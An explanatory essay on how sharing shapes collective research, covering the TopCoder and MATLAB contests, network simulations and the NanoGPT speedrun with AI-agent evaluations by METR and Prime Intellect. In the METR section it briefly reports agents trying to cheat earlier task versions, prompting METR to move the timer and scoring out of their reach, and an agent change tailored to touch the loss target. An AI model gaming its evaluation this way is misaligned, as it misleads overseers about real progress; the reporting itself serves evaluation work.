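Under intermediate disclosure, 30 of the 33 people who submitted something looked at other people's submissions, viewing about 34 each. Another 46 people looked but never submitted. Four-fifths of the viewing took place in the first week. After that, most contestants' scores rose together, close to the best score so far. Under final disclosure, contestants' scores rose and fell largely independently of one another.

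The group that shared code produced a better top program than the group that didn't, with much less work. If the people who answered the survey were typical, the sharing group worked about 330 hours in total and the other group about 650. The best of the 319 separate submissions scored 71, while the best of the 99 submissions that could build on each other scored 100. But the typical contestant who could see the code throughout did slightly worse than one who could not, and the mixed group had the best median by a wide margin.

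Sharing also narrowed the search. Three experts read all 654 submissions and noted which of ten basic techniques each one used, treating every combination as a separate approach. Contestants under intermediate disclosure tried 30% fewer approaches and concentrated on a few of them. Their submissions were about as concentrated as if spread evenly over seven approaches, compared with ten under final disclosure. The approaches they chose were relatively good, since all their submissions used approaches whose best score in any group was above the median for all approaches.

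Some of the narrowing would have happened anyway with fewer people making fewer attempts. Per submission, the sharing group actually tried more different approaches, 0.19 against 0.08. But a small number of submissions will nearly always look more varied by this measure, since the early ones are the most likely to be new. Boudreau and Lakhani could not fully separate the effect of lower effort from the effect of copying, and both probably played a part. (Copying also matters in the MATLAB contests, covered next.)

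*Innovation Experiments* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports that the three groups together produced thirty solutions that beat the existing programs from the US National Institutes of Health and from Harvard, and that the total prize money was only $6,000. *Changing the rules of the game*, an article on using games and contests in biology, reports that some entries were more than 1,000 times as fast as existing methods and that some came close to the highest accuracy possible on the test data. People from outside the field made these improvements with perhaps 1,500 hours of work. Biologists had probably not put much effort into making their programs fast, so we can infer little from the gain about how hard it would be to find the next factor of 1,000.

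### One trial for each rule

The experiment's main weakness is that each rule had only one trial. Boudreau and Lakhani chose this because they wanted groups large enough to show who would enter and how people would influence each other. But it means one unusually good programmer could account for much of the difference in the best scores. The balanced assignment makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because skill ratings only roughly predict results on a particular problem.

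The other high scores in the sharing group don't help much with this. About three people there finished at 94 or above, but they could all have built on the same program, so their results are not independent evidence. The mixed group is more useful because it came between the others on entry, submissions, approaches and best score, as one would expect if disclosure caused the differences. But if the rules had made no difference, it would still have come in the middle on any one measure about a third of the time.

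The evidence for the difference in entry is also weaker than it looks. Boudreau and Lakhani describe the difference as significant and say it became more precise after they adjusted for skill. But in a simple comparison of groups this size, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 46 entrants to 33 about one time in nine. The fall in hours and submissions is better supported.

Another problem is that the groups differed in prizes as well as disclosure. Each group had $1,000 in prizes a week. Under final disclosure, all of it went to the five best entries, with $500 for the winner. Under intermediate disclosure, half went to the five best entries, with $250 for the winner, and half to the people whose code the winners said they had used. According to a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, this makes it hard to tell whether people worked less because others could see their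 code or because winning paid less. The review adds that intermediate disclosure should have attracted weaker programmers, who could copy a strong entry just before the deadline. If so, the fall in entry might understate how much sharing discourages people who expect to do well.

The number of submissions is also an imperfect measure of effort. Under final disclosure, people had to submit a program to find out whether an idea worked, whereas under intermediate disclosure they could often see that someone else had already tried it. Some of the missing 220 submissions were therefore probably duplicated work that sharing made unnecessary.

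Boudreau and Lakhani argue that the trade-off generalises, but warn that the higher scores under intermediate disclosure should not be taken as a general finding. In their view, sharing unfinished work suits problems that have one best approach, where everyone gains by moving towards it quickly. On a problem with many good but unrelated approaches, early sharing could lead everyone to improve a mediocre one. The gene problem seems to have had one best approach, since the group that converged also found the best solution, but nobody could have been sure of that beforehand.

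After the experiment, TopCoder introduced a contest format in which people first work alone and later borrow from each other's code, roughly as the mixed group did. This is a sensible compromise when nobody knows what kind of problem they have. The experiment only partly supports it, because the mixed group had the best typical score but a lower top score than the group that shared from the start.

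### Workers who need no incentives

Many researchers don't compete for prizes. Company employees draw a salary whether or not a colleague uses their code, and AI agents work on whatever they are assigned. The parts of these results that depend on motivation mostly don't apply to such workers.

In another contest that Boudreau and Lakhani ran, this time for NASA, more than 1,000 programmers wrote software to choose the contents of a medical kit for space missions. The researchers paired people of equal skill, asked one member of each pair whether they would rather compete alone or join a team, and gave both members that person's choice. Among those competing alone, people who had chosen to do so worked 14.9 hours on average, and their partners worked 6.6. In teams, the averages were 11.6 and 9.0 hours. Two groups with the same number of equally skilled people can therefore put in very different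 amounts of research effort. For AI agents, the number of agents or the compute they use should be a better guide to the work done than the number of researchers is for people.

If adding a searcher doesn't reduce the others' motivation, it can't make the expected best result worse, but it does require more work. TopCoder's sponsors paid the same prizes however many people entered, and the losing contestants went unpaid. A company that runs AI agents pays for every attempt, including failed ones, so it has to decide whether another is worth the money. When searchers work separately and share nothing, the gain from each additional attempt shrinks quickly, and it shrinks faster if the agents are similar.

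The benefit the sharing group got from reusing code should carry over almost completely to AI agents. If agents can read each other's code without working less, they keep that benefit and avoid the drop from 14.1 hours of work to 10.0. The best evidence is that the sharing group got the top score even though its members worked less. It is unclear how much better the group would have done with the same effort, because the extra hours might have gone into polishing an approach that was already close to its limit.

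The narrowing of the search partly carries over to salaried staff and AI agents. The part caused by low effort would disappear. The part caused by sharing information would remain, because it makes sense for anyone who can see the best solution to start from it, with or without a prize. Unlike a contest organiser, someone in charge of staff or agents can tell some of them to keep working on a different approach even when it is behind.

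## The MATLAB contests, where every entry was public

MathWorks, the company that makes the programming language MATLAB, ran week-long contests from 1998 to 2012 in which contestants could see all of each other's code. TopCoder's intermediate-disclosure group was equally open, but it took part in only one contest. The MATLAB contests had no comparison group working in secret, so they can't be used to measure how much the openness helped, but they do show in detail how people search when everything is visible.

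Each contest set a hard optimisation problem, such as finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities or planning routes for several robots exploring Mars. Ned Gulley of MathWorks explains the rules in *In Praise of Tweaking*. The organisers picked problems that nobody could solve perfectly in a week. A contestant uploaded a program, and a computer ran it on tests that contestants never saw and gave it a score:

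score = k₁ × result + k₂ × e^(k₃ × running time)

The result might be the length of the round trip, and lower scores were better. The organisers tuned the three constants so that neither slow programs nor fast but crude ones would win.

The program, its score and its author's username then appeared on the website. Anyone could open the leading program, change a line and resubmit it under their own name. In Gulley's example, a contestant takes first place by replacing a typed-out list of the numbers from 1 to 10 with MATLAB's shorthand for the same list, which runs faster. Contestants complained about this copying more than anything else, but Gulley thought it also kept them coming back.

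At TopCoder, people who could see each other's code worked less. But the MATLAB contestants submitted an average of 21 entries each, compared with three per person in TopCoder's sharing group. Many of the MATLAB entries took only minutes to write, so the difference in effort was smaller than the difference in entries. The rewards also differed. MathWorks gave out prizes such as T-shirts, and people competed mainly for a place at the top of the list, which they could reach many times in a week. Gulley suspected that large cash prizes would have led to endless quarrels over credit.

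### Small changes and large ones

*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 47,967 entries to 19 contests. On average, the best final program scored 40 times better than the first entry. The score combines the quality of the answer with an exponential penalty for running time, so this isn't a 40-fold saving in computation. Only about 6% of entries took the lead when submitted.

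To find out who had copied whom, Miu and colleagues treated each program as a collection of lines and compared the collections. Two lines matched if they were identical apart from spaces and capitalization.

similarity = 2 × lines in common / (lines in the first program + lines in the second)

If one program has 100 lines, another has 120 and they share 88, their similarity is 176/220, or 0.8. Identical programs score 1 and programs with no lines in common score 0. The measure ignores the order of the lines, but this matters little because shuffled code rarely works. Entries to different contests shared 8 lines on average, while entries to the same contest shared 200, so a high score almost certainly means copying. A low score is weaker evidence of originality, because a copied program with renamed variables would also score low.

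Half of all entries had a similarity above 0.9 to the leading program at the time. The entries that took the lead fell into two clusters. Most were "tweaks", small changes to the previous leader, and a few were "leaps", which had little code in common with it.

| | Tweaks | Leaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio among all entries | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| Ratio among entries that took the lead | 16 | 1 |
| Average gain when successful, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0033 |
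| Earlier entries that the successful code came from | 64 | 36 |

These ratios imply that a tweak was five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead, and failed leaps had the worst scores. But a successful leap gained about 11 times as much as a successful tweak, so leaps supplied roughly 40% of the total improvement despite being only 6% of successful entries. Per attempt, a leap gained perhaps one and a half to two times as much as a tweak. This doesn't necessarily mean that competitors tried too few leaps, because leaps took far longer to write and a few very large jumps account for much of their average. Leaps also gave people new code to tweak, and Gulley describes swarms of competitors tightening up each new approach.

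As everyone worked on the leader's code, the entries became more alike. Miu and colleagues counted the different lines of code in each successive 1% of a contest's entries, and the count fell by about 14% with every further tenth of the contest. Copying also had a large benefit, because a contestant who started from the leader's code got everything its author had inherited. The average entry contained code that traced back to 49 earlier entries, although its author had usually copied from only two or three recent ones. A successful entry had code from 19 different people on average.

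However, a new approach had to beat a program that many people had already improved. Miu and colleagues warn that contestants tended to neglect ideas that did not take the lead immediately, and that the group did not necessarily end up with the best solution. In a 2009 contest, contestants left one family of programs for another and later returned to the first, so a group can abandon an approach too early.

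### Which mix of copying and invention worked

About 30% of contestants submitted a single entry, and only 22% ever took the lead. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020) compared 1,964 contestants by how closely their entries resembled the leading entry at the time. The "incurable mavericks", who always wrote their own code, and the "extreme conservatives", who submitted only close copies, rarely took the lead. The most successful contestants both wrote their own code and submitted close copies.

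In a statistical model, people whose entries were on average 0.1 more similar to the leader had about 40% higher odds of ever taking the lead. If the gap between their most and least similar entries was 0.1 wider, the odds were nearly 50% higher. But a person with one entry has a gap of zero, and each further entry can widen the gap and gives another chance to lead. Leading contestants submitted ten times as many entries as the rest, and the model did not adjust for this. Some of the apparent benefit of varying one's similarity to the leader therefore probably comes from trying more often. In a second model, which predicted the average quality of a person's entries, the effects were in the same direction, and this model is less affected by the problem.

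Miu and colleagues conclude that a group will progress fastest if it has many flexible people. Their evidence is stronger for individuals than for groups, because nobody compared groups with different mixes of people. A maverick who never leads may still write a piece of code that a later winner uses.

Contestants also seem to have copied more from people with strong reputations. Later entries were more similar to programs by people who had led at some point than to programs by others, even when those past leaders' programs were not leading and after adjusting for scores. The effect carried over from one contest to another. Similarity doesn't prove copying, since two programs may both draw on a third. But if reputation does attract copying, a good idea from an unknown contestant could go unnoticed even when the program's score is public.

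### How full visibility can mislead a group

When results depend partly on luck, a group that shares everything can give up on a good idea too early. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example with four medical researchers. An old treatment is well understood, and a new one is better, though nobody knows this yet. The researchers initially believe the new treatment is better with probabilities 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

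Suppose both tests go slightly badly, each giving a result that has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. If all four researchers see both results, their beliefs that the new treatment is better fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are below one half, so nobody tests it again, even if it is better. If it is better, this happens 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her belief would have fallen to 0.56, and she would have run another test.

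Zollman, a philosopher of science, then simulated larger groups over many rounds. In some groups, researchers were arranged in a ring and each saw only the results of their two neighbours. In others, everyone saw all the results. The rings were slower but more often settled on the better treatment. He also simulated every possible network of three to six people and found the same trade-off. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had the minimum number of links needed to connect everyone.

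Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with other settings and found that rings had an advantage mostly when the new treatment was only slightly better than the old one, groups were small, and researchers collected little data per round. In Zollman's simulations, the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. With ten researchers, each treating 1,000 patients a round, the gap in reliability between rings and fully connected groups shrank to under two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

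With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them. But the fully connected group took 20 rounds on average and the ring 1,977. If a round took a month, the fully connected group would need less than two years and the ring about 165. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better protection against early mistakes, such as having some stubborn researchers keep testing an unpopular idea, or requiring more data before anyone drops one. Either would let everyone keep seeing all the results.

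A group can also settle too early when every score is exact. Suppose each possible program is a point on a map, and its height shows how good it is. If the map has one hill, anyone who keeps making small improvements reaches the top, but if it has many, people who only go uphill get stuck on the hill where they started. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated searchers who moved to a neighbour's position when it was higher than anything they could find nearby. Groups with faster communication did worse in the long run because everyone soon gathered on the same hill.

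This resembles the MATLAB contests more closely than Zollman's model does, because contestants saw a score for every program and could tell which was best. Chess programmers were in a similar position before they adopted the neural network from shogi.

### Experiments with people

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, tested the idea in 256 online experiments with groups of 16. Players had 15 rounds to find oil on a map of a desert, and the experimenters varied who could see whose results. The payoffs had misleading local peaks, which were supposed to favour slow communication, yet well-connected groups did better. Mason and Watts concluded that the simulations were wrong about how people decide when to copy and when to explore.

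The oil game may have been a poor test. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) compared simulated groups on 100 random versions of the round-trip problem, with different numbers of cities. The network mattered most on versions of medium difficulty and made little difference on very easy or very hard ones. On the hardest versions, even a good solution was little help in finding the best one. The oil game may have fallen outside the middle range, since Mason and Watts found no significant difference between networks in the chance of finding the best spot. Players also had only 15 rounds, which probably favoured groups that spread good finds quickly.

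Other experiments favoured less communication:

- In an earlier study by Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, people guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' scores. Members of a group tended to converge on similar solutions even when there was an equally good alternative.
- Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 data science competitions in which people built statistical models and adopted a new solution only if it was better. This is the closest of these experiments to work on algorithms. Groups with slower communication consistently found better solutions.
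- Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, asked people to develop a virtual treatment for a virus. Some groups of six shared everything, while others worked in three pairs that swapped members twice.

According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, Derex and Boyd recruited 144 students, and the best treatments required two separate intermediate discoveries. ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that 58% of the partly connected groups found the most complex treatments, while none of the fully connected groups did. If the 24 groups were split evenly, 58% would be seven out of twelve, and chance would rarely produce a gap that wide. But the task suited separate pairs well, because a group that quickly agreed on one route was likely to miss the discovery on the other, while pairs could find different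 pieces and combine them after swapping members.

The pairs still had to meet eventually, because nobody could combine two halves of a solution without seeing both. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review, cites modelling in which a moderate number of links between people works best, because too many reduce variety and too few prevent people from combining ideas.

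The effect of sharing also depends on how people use the information. In simulations by Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, groups did better in dense networks when people copied the most common solution among their contacts, and in sparse networks when they copied the best performer. MATLAB contestants mostly copied the best performer, so this result suggests they would have done better seeing less of each other's work.

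*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulated searchers who could either copy a contact or ask what improvements the contact would see from the searcher's own position. Because each searcher had a different skill, the answers revealed options that the searcher would have missed. On a rugged map, when a fully connected group of 16 only copied, its best solution was worse than the best found by 16 searchers working alone, though its average member did better. When the searchers mostly asked for advice, the fully connected group found better solutions than either the separate searchers or a group linked in a line.

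Akçakır and colleagues offer this as a way to reconcile Lazer and Friedman's simulation with Mason and Watts's experiment. It explains part of the disagreement, but seeing where others found oil, as in the experiment, seems closer to copying than to asking for advice. The MATLAB contestants did some of both, since many copied the leading entry and then added an improvement its author had missed.

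Sharing can also widen one part of a search while narrowing another. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave groups of 16 a mystery to solve and varied how tightly the members were clustered. People in tightly clustered groups looked up fewer facts that others had already found, but they also proposed fewer different theories. The most clustered groups solved the problem best overall, so on that task avoiding duplicated work mattered more than having extra theories.

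### Rugged problems, noisy scores and deadlines

The shape of the problem matters most when scores are accurate. If steady small improvements lead to the best solution, everyone should see everything, because no one can get stuck at a local optimum. If the problem has many local optima, early sharing may lead everyone to improve the same mediocre approach, a risk Boudreau and Lakhani raised after the TopCoder experiment.

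When scores are unreliable, one unlucky result can turn everyone against a good method. That risk was small in the MATLAB contests, where each program ran on a set of tests and got a definite score. It is larger when tests are expensive, researchers can run only a few, and the methods differ by very little, as often happens in AI research. Hiding results can reduce the risk, but researchers need each other's data most when data are scarce. Repeating promising experiments, as Fishtest does with its test games, is usually better.

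The balance also depends on how much time the group has. A fully connected group is usually ahead early on because everyone can adopt the best solution found so far. A group that keeps working on several approaches needs time to develop them, and if the deadline comes first, the extra variety is wasted. Akçakır and colleagues suggest getting the benefits of both by asking for advice first and copying later.

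MathWorks tried a simpler version of this. From 2004, contestants could see no scores on the first day, not even their own. On the second day they saw only how their own entries ranked, and from the third day everything was public. The aim was to make people explore on their own before they could copy each other. Miu and colleagues left the first two days out of their analysis, and the problems changed from contest to contest, so the records don't show whether the delay led to better programs. An organiser could find out by giving randomly chosen groups the same problem with different delays. That would be much cheaper with AI agents, which can also converge on one approach.

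## The NanoGPT speedrun: a small open community and its AI entrants

The NanoGPT speedrun works much like the MATLAB contests, since anyone can take the leading program, improve it and submit it, but it has no closing date. Competitors train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as they can on fixed hardware, so each record is a small piece of algorithmic progress in AI, the field that people most want to forecast. AI agents have set some of the records, and researchers have also run agents on the task under controlled conditions.

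The contest's rules are in its public code repository, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024). Competitors must train a model on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text, meaning it typically gives a probability of about 4% to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. They can change almost anything except the stream of text that the model learns from. Because results vary between runs, they must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target, with less than a 1% chance that luck explains it. The starting program, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, took 45 minutes.

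Every record's code is public, along with a description of the idea and often a link to the paper it came from. The main reward is publicity. Failed experiments mostly stay private, unlike on Fishtest, where they are public.

### Where the ideas came from

In April 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the first 77 records. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A METR researcher went through the code changes with help from Anthropic's Claude and sorted each record by where its main idea came from.

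| Origin | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported: a technique taken directly from a paper or library | A faster software library for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones | 6.7 times |
| Adapted: existing work with significant changes | Shortcuts between layers, in a pattern from an older type of network | 3.0 times |
| Invented: an idea that began in the speedrun | Muon, a new rule for adjusting the model's weights | 1.6 times |

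Imported ideas therefore accounted for more than half of the progress and invented ideas for about a seventh, counting each doubling of speed equally. Muon alone cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, which is about half of the progress from invented ideas. Even Muon had an outside source, as Jordan recalls that a draft paper Jeremy Bernstein sent him prompted the experiments with the calculation at Muon's core.

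The contributors were fast partly because many other people had already done much of the research. In November 2024, for example, one contributor cut the time from 7.2 minutes to about 5 by switching to a newly released attention tool, whose developers had done the hard part. If R counts only the contributors' hours, it leaves out most of the work behind the 31-fold gain, much as the Fishtest log leaves out the shogi programmers' work. The sorting depends on one researcher's judgement, and a record can mix several ideas, but the imported share is so large that moderate errors would not change this conclusion.

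Outside ideas mattered most at the start. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records were inventions. The early contributors were catching up with published research, and after that they had to find more improvements themselves. Ideas also spread from the speedrun to other projects, as when the developers of the large language models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a 2025 post, notes that many of the newer improvements had not yet been published outside the repository, so outsiders could learn them only by reading the code.

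### What each 1% cost

In a July 2026 follow-up, METR estimated that people had spent about 1,650 hours on the records up to April 2026, or $250,000 at $150 an hour. By these figures, roughly the first 330 hours made training 14 times as fast, and the next 1,300 hours sped it up by only another factor of 2.3. Since January 2025, each further 1% improvement in speed has taken about 16 hours.

To get these numbers, METR interviewed two prolific contributors and asked how long they had spent on six of their records. Their estimates ranged from 5 to 40 hours per record and totaled 142 hours, for a combined gain of 9.8%. METR also gave an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, the code changes, discussions and timing logs for every record. It asked the model to estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed, split into research, implementation and experiments, and warned it that a finished solution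 makes the path to it look easier than it was.

The AI judge's estimates averaged about 10 hours for each 1%. They were too low for the six records covered in the interviews, so METR multiplied every estimate by 1.58, which raised the average to about 16 hours. This adjustment explains part of the agreement between the two methods, and it makes the final estimate depend on what two people remembered about six records. METR's 95% range for the multiplier is 1.07 to 2.62, which would put the total between about 1,100 and 2,700 hours. The judge was also poor at ranking individual records. For example, one contributor spent 40 hours reading and experimenting before submitting a small change, but the judge's estimate was 7 hours.

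The estimates are more likely to be too low than too high, for several reasons:

- People who tried and never set a record don't appear at all. Ten of the 38 contributors up to April account for 90% of the speedup, which METR takes as a sign that no large group is missing, but a list of successes can't show how many people failed.
- The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The interviews include the failures they connected with a particular record, but not all of their background work. One of the two put his thinking and chatting with others at about 500 hours over the year, which alone would add 30% to the total.
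- The hours leave out upstream research. By the judge's estimates, an imported idea cost about 2 hours for each 1%, and an invented one about eight times as much. The gap is mostly the work that the authors of papers and libraries had already done.

Computing costs, which METR also left out, were small. Each of the two contributors spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

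Between January 2025 and April 2026, training became about twice as fast, while the effort needed for each further 1% speedup hardly rose. In the growth model, with a constant number of people working, a doubling of quality multiplies that effort by 2^β, so the nearly flat trend puts β at about zero. The two contributors also felt that the work had not become slower, because better tools and intuition had roughly made up for the shortage of easy ideas.

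METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and one doubling is not much evidence. With the β of 0.48 estimated for Stockfish, the effort needed for each 1% improvement would have risen by about 40%, and a judge that can estimate 40 hours of work as 7 might well miss that increase. A β of zero would also make r infinite, so forecasts should not use it. Still, the data fit poorly with a β of 1 or more, which would have at least doubled the effort.

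The much steeper rise around January 2025, from about $200 for each 1% to about $2,500, is better explained by a dwindling supply of ready-made ideas from outside than by ideas suddenly getting harder to find. This matters more for forecasting progress than the exact value of β, because a group that relies on outside research can't count on the same returns once it has caught up with that research.

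Progress also stalled from January to July 2025, when the record time stayed near three minutes. If each 1% improvement took the same effort before and after the stall, the most likely explanation is that fewer people were trying. Nobody has a monthly count of the people working on the speedrun, so the records can't be used to estimate λ.

### METR's agents and the price of a human hour

In June 2025, AI agents were far behind the human contributors. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of one record and asked them to match the next, for 19 successive records. Without hints, the agents recovered less than 20% of the human speedup on average. They did better when given a description of the missing idea, though the best models of the time still struggled. This experiment varied only what the agents were told, so it is the cleanest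 evidence that they gained from seeing other people's work.

By early 2026, four AI systems had shared credit for official records, each with a human. METR judged their ideas fairly shallow, but no more so than many recent human ideas. One system found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months even though the code was public. The records don't show how many attempts failed, how much computing the agents used or how much their human partners steered them.

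METR tested six AI models working alone, starting from the 78th record of 85.6 seconds. Each agent had five days, 32 chips and a budget of up to $10,000 to cover both the model and the chips. METR then re-ran the results many times to rule out luck, and the improvements found by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, equivalent to one or two typical human records.

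To compare these gains with human work, METR introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. If human progress costs $2,500 per 1%, the horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8, $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and zero for the two models that made no progress. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.3% with its first $3,300 and spent most of the rest of its budget gaining another 0.2%. People would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

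METR suggests that a company may gain little by stopping each agent at $1,000 and starting another, because agents may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement. A second run would then mostly find the same improvements as the first.

The horizons depend heavily on the human cost, the least certain number in the calculation. If the human cost is $1,000 for each 1%, GPT-5.5's horizon falls to $160, and if it is $10,000, the horizon rises to $9,400. Since METR's figure for human cost is probably too low, the agents were probably better value than the headline horizons suggest. The set-up was also wasteful, because experiments made up 70–90% of most runs' cost. METR expects a better set-up would have saved money without raising the final speedup by much.

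The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change kept training until the loss happened to touch the target, which is tailored to this test and would not help anyone train another model. The maintainer called most of the agents' work "fiddling with knobs", but liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads the training text. METR had found agents trying to cheat in earlier versions of the task and had moved the timer and scoring out of their reach.

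### Agents that could see the public records

The speedrun also has an optimizer track, in which the model and data are fixed. Competitors change how the model learns from its errors to reach the same loss in as few training steps as possible, however long each step takes. The company Prime Intellect used this track to test agents that could see the latest public work and, three months later, to test agents that could not.

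In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks. The models could read the public records and other people's open submissions. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

Both agents were good at tuning and at combining methods, but the methods came mostly from people. An important part of the best program was Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a contributor had recently submitted. Opus noticed it only because a restart made it look at the public submissions again. Neither agent reliably checked for new ones while it was working. GPT-5.5 hardly looked at the public repository, and took about 74 hours to get from one variant of Muon to a close relative that was also public. It had reached only 3,296 steps when the two agents exchanged their best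 ideas, and 3,205 afterwards. (Later sections cover agents that communicate throughout.)

Prime Intellect also ran a session in which every idea had to be new. The agents wrote down many ideas, but none improved on the baseline. So the record of 2,930 depended on the open community around the agents, although they might have found an improvement in a longer session.

### Agents cut off from the internet

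In August, Prime Intellect removed the agents' internet access, partly because it suspected that they had been focusing too much on existing submissions. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models. Each run used eight chips, and some lasted more than a week. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. The best public claim by then was 2,600 steps.

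| Agent | Access to other people's current work | Fewest steps | Best human result at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, May | Yes | 2,930 | 2,990 |
| GPT-5.5, May | Yes | 2,950 | 2,990 |
| Fable 5, August | No | 2,726 | 2,600 |
| Opus 5, August | No | 2,920 | 2,600 |
| Opus 4.8, August | No | 3,018 | 2,600 |
| GPT-5.5, August | No | 3,234 | 2,600 |

GPT-5.5 did much worse without access to the public records, but it also had far fewer resources. The two agents in May together used about 14,000 chip-hours and received around 100 human interventions, most of them routine checks, while GPT-5.5's best run in August used about 210 chip-hours. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of seeing other people's work from the effect of time and computing power. Fable 5 passed May's record without access to the public records, so a better model more than made up for the loss of current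 information.

Public code reaches AI systems through training even when they can't go online, though some months late. When METR started agents from a record set in November 2024, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and then used ideas from later records. METR discarded those runs, and found no sign that the models had learned of anything after the 78th record. Agents in the August runs will have learned of older papers on the subject in the same way.

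This may explain why none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect found that almost every model arrived at the same winning ideas, all similar to ones in the published literature. Isolated agents can't copy each other, but they can still reach the same ideas if they learned from the same papers. Prime Intellect also had the impression that, in a few trial runs, agents with a tool for searching papers were slightly less creative than those without it, which would fit the narrowing at TopCoder.

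The strong models differed from the weak ones in how they handled noisy results. Two runs of the same program give slightly different losses, and the gain from a useful change may be smaller than that difference. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or took their own coding error as proof that the idea was bad. A single agent was making the same mistake as the medical researchers in Zollman's example. Stronger models repeated borderline tests three times, did eight runs only when the result justified it, and went back to rejected ideas after the program had changed. When Fable 5 could find no single change that helped, it tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

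The ranking of the models is also noisy. Two runs with the same model and the same software connecting it to its tools ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising. If the results follow a normal distribution, picking the best of three runs makes a model look about 40 steps better than it typically is. That is small next to Fable 5's lead, but larger than many of the gaps further down the list. *Prime Agent* (2026), a paper on the connecting software, found that the choice of software made little difference to the final records compared with the noise.

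### From 86 seconds to 6.7

The record time on the main track fell quickly after METR's analysis. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that an automated system from the company Recursive cut it from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, a gain of nearly 3% and about twice what Opus 4.8 achieved in METR's runs. Many small improvements followed, and by the autumn the record was 67.6 seconds.

Two large jumps then ended the steady pattern. One record combined several changes, including a table of 84.6 million entries for short sequences of tokens, and cut the time to 39.9 seconds. At the end of October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut it to 6.7 seconds, a larger speedup than all the progress between January 2025 and the previous record. The total speedup since the speedrun began is now about 400-fold.

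Brunborg's method uses the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle. They go through 37 billion tokens of text and record which token followed each sequence of words. During training, the model receives the most common next tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints help most with text that appears only a few times, such as a passage from *Moby-Dick*, which a small model can't memorise from so few examples, but most of the overall gain came from ordinary short phrases.

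At METR's rate of 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, going from 67.6 to 6.7 seconds should have taken about 3,700 hours, more than twice METR's estimate for the first two years. The period METR studied contained no such jump, since no single record after January 2025 had gained more than 8%. METR had warned that its method works best when progress is smooth. A rate calculated from a period without large jumps can therefore be badly wrong about the next few months, and here it was much too pessimistic.

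It is less clear how much of this jump counts as learning more from the same data. The record from January 2025 trained on about 0.7 billion tokens, and the hints come from a collection some 50 times as large. A model trained for months on far more text will already have learned many of the phrases that the hints provide, so the method may help it much less. The speedrun can't show whether it does, because it tests every idea on one small model.

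## AI laboratories: more staff, more code written by AI, less publication

The speedrun's entrants test their ideas on one small model and publish whatever works. The leading AI laboratories, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test ideas at every size up to the largest models anyone trains, and they publish less and less of what they learn. Their staff, computing power and model quality have all grown rapidly, and AI systems now write most of their code. Forecasters most want to know λ and r for these companies, but outsiders have to estimate both from poor data.

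### Staff, computers and papers

Estimates of staff growth at AI laboratories vary by source. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* compares press reports collected by Epoch AI with figures from market research firms. In the press reports, staff grew 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold at Anthropic. In the market research figures, staff grew twofold a year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at Google DeepMind.

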